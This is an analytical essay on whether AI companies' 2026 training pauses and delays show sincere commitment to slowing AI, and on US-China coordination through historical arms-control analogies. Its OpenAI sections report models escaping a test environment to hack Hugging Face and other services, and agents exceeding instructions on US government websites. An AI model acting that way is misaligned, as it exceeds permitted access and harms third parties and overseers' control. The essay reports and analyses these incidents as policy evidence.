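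Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies specified how capable a model would have to be before they paused development, and without that threshold a company can hardly break a promise to pause.

Even clear breaches would have carried no formal penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, and no institution had the authority to decide who was right.

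### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both raised the possibility of slowing down before the summer's security incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development, days after Anthropic called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

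In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models for research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI was also cautious because it had concluded on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra model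 might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no total. One continuing burden was monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used. This may be better evidence of the company's priorities than a two-week pause, because it continues after public attention fades. But outsiders cannot see most of the monitoring system, and OpenAI could scale it back at any time.

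### The September statements, another pause and the White House accord

Amodei published his first pacing essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, 12 September, warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. According to Berkowitz, the other company heads responded that day. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote at 11 a.m. that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. but said the details needed working through.

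None of the companies promised to stop developing AI. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that progress would "still seem fast." Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but did not think pacing meant ending innovation, according to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala).

The company heads also had political reasons to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

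Two weeks later, OpenAI did pause training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours earlier, on 25 September, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

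On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had therefore met the condition it set for itself, but it had also judged for itself whether the condition was met.

While that training was on hold, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord is one page long, and Basu reports that it refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations." Amodei called it "a start." David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies agreed to checks on their models but did not agree to slow development. Trump had already told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," and at the signing he supported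 a rapid expansion of data centres, The Straits Times reported.

Other news that day made OpenAI's caution look less principled. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first break-ins. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which makes postponing a stock market listing look like less of a sacrifice.

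### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, which distinguishes it from both of OpenAI's pauses.

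In February, Anthropic stopped promising to pause unilaterally, but nine months later it was delaying a model even though no other company was doing so. A company can therefore show more restraint than its written policy promises, as well as less.

The delay does not cover all of Anthropic's research, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. But the company took other steps as well:

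- It moved technical staff to work on safeguards. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that more than 100 people changed jobs.
- It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- After training any model that "advances the frontier," it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company calls this rule experimental.

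Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Anthropic's voluntary rule requires a wait of less than a quarter of 60 days. A company would behave this way if it were willing to slow down a little by itself and much more if its rivals had to do the same.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase. OpenAI gives up nothing by making this proposal, though following such limits could eventually require a large sacrifice.

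### Would a developer without convictions have done the same?

The 2026 record contains several acts that a faker could have afforded, so they would not have separated it from a sincere developer.

| Act | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check it? | How easily could it back out? | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks of some training, a longer wait for the largest run, more monitoring | Not in detail | Easily | Preventing another break-in |
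| Statements of 12 September | Almost nothing | The words are public, but they set no target | Easily, with some embarrassment | Avoiding stricter laws |
| OpenAI's September pause | Lost training time | Not in detail | Easily | Containing the damage from new disclosures |
| White House accord | Audits and more board oversight | Partly, once auditors report | No legal penalty | Pleasing the president, avoiding regulation |
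| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Perhaps, through METR's team | It could start training any day | A gap it would have had anyway, politics |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Two weeks for each major model | Perhaps, through METR's team | Easily, since it is an experiment | Influencing future laws |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of conviction, because any company whose models had broken into other people's computers would want to prevent a repeat, if only to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. But the pauses do show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important training without collapsing, which other companies might have doubted.

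Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest, but commenters on StanislavKrym's post tried. One, Archimedes, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its computing power to refine them. If so, the company lost nothing by waiting. Another noticed that the delay would end around the time the new Congress took office, when lawmakers might be deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

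The delay also came at a convenient time for Anthropic's finances. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company went public on 19 November in a record share sale that raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, when Anthropic already had the money. But Anthropic now has shareholders who may punish it for falling behind, and a company that cared only about its share price would have had little reason to advertise a delay.

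Other commenters defended Anthropic. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that moving researchers out of capabilities work is expensive too. Jacob Young thought that after such a public announcement, an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible at a company where hundreds of employees signed the pacing statement, but the employee would have to know that the original schedule had been different.

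Afterimage, another commenter, did not expect Amodei to fake a pause yet, because Anthropic would lose its reputation for a very small gain, but thought this might change in the last few months before superintelligence. If Anthropic is holding back now to protect its reputation, its behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do once superintelligence was close enough to be worth more than that reputation.

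Dearnaley also observed that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn because of its safety problems. Anthropic would therefore have given up less by waiting, because its main rival had just had to wait too. But pacing could also begin this way, with each company using the other's delay as a chance to slow down safely.

Fear of regulation cannot explain everything the companies did. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI raised the idea of slowing down, before the break-ins made it popular in Congress. But they may have expected regulation eventually, and a company that helps write the rules can benefit from them.

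Even an ambiguous sacrifice can be useful to a rival. Suppose a rival starts out 40% confident that a company shares its conviction. It then asks how likely a committed company and an uncommitted one would each have been to do what the company did. With these invented figures, its confidence changes as follows:

| What the company did | Chance if committed | Chance if uncommitted | Rival's confidence afterwards |
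|---|---|---|---|
| Paused after a break-in | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Delayed a model without an incident | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Delayed a model when a gap was due anyway | 60% | 55% | 42% |
| Gave up the computing power it would need to race | 30% | 2% | 91% |

In the first section's example, a developer with an internal cost *k* of 3 needed to see at least a 50% chance that its rival would pace. A delay without an incident would raise its confidence above 50%, provided it also expected a committed rival to trust it in return. If the gap was due anyway, its confidence would stay below 50%. Anthropic could therefore make its sacrifice much more informative by letting METR's team confirm when pretraining had been due to start and how the company used the computing power instead.

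### Earlier sacrifices

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes an early case, in which Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became widely known, while Anthropic did not release Claude until the following March.

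Few people were then pressing AI companies to slow down, so Anthropic had little to gain politically by waiting. But the public learned about the decision afterwards, from Anthropic itself, which was a small company and may have had practical reasons not to launch a product. The delay failed to prevent a race, because a competitor released a chatbot first. That experience could make a sincere company less willing to wait alone again.

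Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 is better evidence of sincerity. Outsiders could watch the dispute as it happened. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. A company that was only pretending to be committed to restraint would probably have accepted the terms.

But the refusal also won Anthropic admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic could not have been sure how customers would react, so this does not prove that it acted for the publicity. The larger difficulty for a rival is that a company can refuse to build certain weapons and still develop its models as fast as possible.

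### Whether the steps are large enough

A sincere sacrifice may still do little to reduce the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Anthropic's announcement but thought it did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on 1 December, Lifland (2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

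| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty. In the same model, postponing pretraining for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so small because the company's other research continues, and its staff can keep looking for better training methods to use when pretraining starts.

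Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead and lose it customers, while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. A rival who wants to know whether Anthropic is sincere should look at how much Anthropic gives up, but everyone else has more reason to care about how long dangerous AI is delayed.

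Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. Dearnaley defended Anthropic's more limited approach with the argument that has led each safety-minded company to join the race: powerful AI is more likely to go well if that company builds it than if a rival does. A short delay is compatible with that argument.

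### What rivals still do not know

None of these acts shows what a company would do if restraint meant losing to a competitor. OpenAI paused when its own models had misbehaved, and Anthropic delayed when its main rival had recently lost time. Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei's essay, but rivals still need to know whether SpaceX or Google would hold back a finished model while a competitor released one.

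Two dates will provide better evidence. The companies that agreed to hire outside auditors have until 31 December to do so, and anyone will be able to see which ones have. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. That decision would be more informative if Anthropic published its standard beforehand and let METR report whether the company had met it. If Anthropic fell short and waited again while a rival moved ahead, competitors would have much stronger reason to believe its promises.

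## Whether shared convictions can reach developers in China

Amodei warns that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over competitors in China. That warning would still apply even if the American developers came to trust one another completely.

Suppose the leading American company is eight months ahead and its Chinese rivals keep going at full speed. If the company halves its pace, they catch up after 16 months. If it slows by a quarter, they catch up after 32. In both cases, the most advanced AI is by then eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. The company can spread this delay over a longer period, but it cannot delay progress by more than eight months without falling behind.

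Amodei therefore wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls," which restrict sales of advanced chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland himself thinks the slowdown needed is far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He favours a pause, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

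The two mainly disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. American companies might manage without China if it takes eight months, but if it takes ten years, someone has to persuade the Chinese government.

### How experts can change what governments want

The political scientist Peter Haas thought experts could sometimes spread shared convictions across borders. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes and effects, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. These networks have the most influence when governments are unsure where their own interests lie. In one of Haas's cases, Algeria's government at first suspected that rules against polluting the Mediterranean would hold back poorer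 countries, but it came to support them as marine scientists gained influence within it. Chinese officials could similarly suspect that pacing AI development would hold their country back.

A moral conviction raises the internal cost *k*, whereas experts mostly change what a government expects to gain by winning. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 5 and losing control of AI is worth −5. If a government thinks the chance of losing control is 10%, it expects 4 from racing against a rival that paces, which is more than the 3 it would get if both paced. If its scientists convince it that the chance is 30%, it expects only 2 and would rather pace. But it may still race if it expects its rival to race, so each government also needs to know that the other has changed its mind.

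### Pugwash and missile defence

In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began a series of private meetings, named after Pugwash, the Canadian village where they first met. At a 1964 meeting in India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented American scientists' argument that missile defence was dangerous, though many people thought it harmless because it would only protect a country from attack. They said that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side might also be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left.

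Soviet leaders were unconvinced. When US defence secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin angrily defended a country's right to protect its people. Yet five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that American strategists and scientists developed the idea of arms control, won over their own government and then passed the idea to Soviet colleagues through Pugwash and similar meetings. Matthew Evangelista used Soviet sources to trace the idea further in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He pointed out that outsiders had few ways to reach the top of a centralised state like the Soviet Union, but could achieve a lot once they did. Outsiders could reach American officials more easily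 but had more trouble changing policy. China today resembles the Soviet Union in this respect.

Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered. There is good evidence that their argument reached Moscow, but weaker evidence that it was decisive. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system that might have been better, so Soviet leaders may have wanted a treaty simply to stop the Americans from overtaking them. Many Soviet officers never accepted that their country was safer without missile defenses. Soviet delegates to Pugwash also needed their government's permission to attend, so it is hard to tell when they were giving their own opinions.

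The treaty also did not depend on trust, because missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build, and each side could watch for them by satellite. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### Germ weapons after the ban

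Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several other agreements, including the convention on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed that convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the programme it had promised to end.

The convention banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ovchinnikov used the kind of access to leaders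 that Evangelista credits with helping arms control.

Some people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Without inspections, a country that complied had no good way to prove it.

Friendly contact between scientists did not expose the fraud. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban and knew Soviet colleagues well, considered their explanation plausible during the 1980s. He could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team then traced the outbreak to the laboratory. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain and described the programme.

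The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s could expect most colleagues to comply, because those colleagues needed grants and publications. A biologist in a secret Soviet laboratory needed neither, and he could share his Western colleagues' understanding of germs while working for a government that wanted to use germs as weapons.

### What Chinese scientists and companies say about AI

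Berkowitz wrote in September that "no one in China" was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment." If this means no leading Chinese developer had publicly proposed slowing down, the Chinese statements described here don't contradict it. But concern about losing control of AI is well established among senior Chinese scientists.

Andrew Yao, who is dean of Tsinghua University's AI college and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and two Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group has met in or near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao among the signatories of its first three statements. The fourth statement warned that some AI systems already tend to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The scientists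 later presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

The 2026 London statement calls for governments to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) also mentions loss of control as a challenge, but the priorities it lists are safeguards, testing and protecting infrastructure. None of these requires slowing AI development, so governments can agree to keep dangerous tools from criminals while still racing each other to develop AI.

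These scientists have some influence at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Its leading figures include Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. This is close to the process Haas described, in which experts take a shared belief into government. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and his call for attention to existential risks. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection does not show how common such views are.

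Chinese companies have made promises too. One, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises included having teams responsible for safety, testing their models and disclosing more about them, but they did not set a level of capability at which they would stop. Signing the Seoul commitments did little to earn Zhipu American trust. In January 2025 the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, alleging that it was helping China's military modernise.

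The developers' own convictions may also matter less in China. Since 2023, companies have had to undergo government security assessments before offering chatbots to the Chinese public. A government with that power could order its developers to slow down or speed up, whatever they believed.

### What the two governments say

China's government has repeatedly endorsed human control of AI. President Xi Jinping told US President Trump at the White House in September that their countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Li and Yan's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026)). Xinhua reported that he repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November (Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026)). In public, Trump was less willing to accept limits. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI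 (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

But Xi gave up nothing by saying this. A country that is behind benefits if the one ahead accepts limits, and it can promise human control of AI without slowing its development. Experts and officials also have different priorities. In written submissions before one international meeting on AI in summer 2026, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

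Each side can also interpret the other's caution as a trick or a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that the United States called for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. These restrictions extend the American lead, which allows more time for pacing, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that pacing is about safety. In November, days after the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

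### The incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. On 24 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that China had accepted an emergency hotline for AI when a reporter asked, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

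If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into American computers, for example, a prompt warning over a hotline might keep the United States from mistaking the accident for an attack. But by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

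Chinese commentators recognised this gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States first had to agree on what counted as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

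After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump went further, saying that he and Xi had agreed to set common AI safety rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Yang and Wang's report mentions communication and coordination on AI risks but no agreement on rules.

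### What scientists could prepare, and what they could not replace

| Agreement | What it limits | What the other side can see |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Interceptors and large radars | Most of it, by satellite |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing and making germ weapons | Very little, because weapons plants resemble vaccine plants |
| A possible US–China pacing agreement | How fast AI becomes more capable | Large data centres, but not what their chips are doing |

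A pacing agreement would fall between the other two. Satellites can find a big data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving customers or training a more capable model. Even if Yao and Bengio agreed about every danger, they might still be unable to tell their governments what was happening inside the other country's data centres.

Shared belief among experts also does not determine what leaders will do later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They describe two problems that would also affect a promise to slow down. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful, and the people in charge may change, or change their minds. Voters also may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell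 and Guest are more hopeful if the other country is unsure of the United States' intentions and future capabilities, because some reassurance may then be enough to keep it from starting a preventive war.

Governments might also misunderstand private restraint. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials see Anthropic the same way, they may interpret its recent delay as a government tactic and would want to know what every other American project was doing.

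Before politicians are ready to sign an agreement, scientists can still make one more likely by working out how to verify it. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, automatic seismometers to distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes without letting foreign inspectors roam the country. The governments could not agree on inspections, so their 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. In 1986, a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site, with American scientists there to run them. Soviet officials had resisted such access for decades.

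American and Chinese researchers could try something similar with a small data centre and an old model. One team would either train the model or serve customers with it, and the other would try to tell which it was doing from agreed measurements, such as records of how the chips communicated. The teams would learn whether the method worked without exposing anything valuable. If it did, they could then test it with operators who were trying to deceive the other team.
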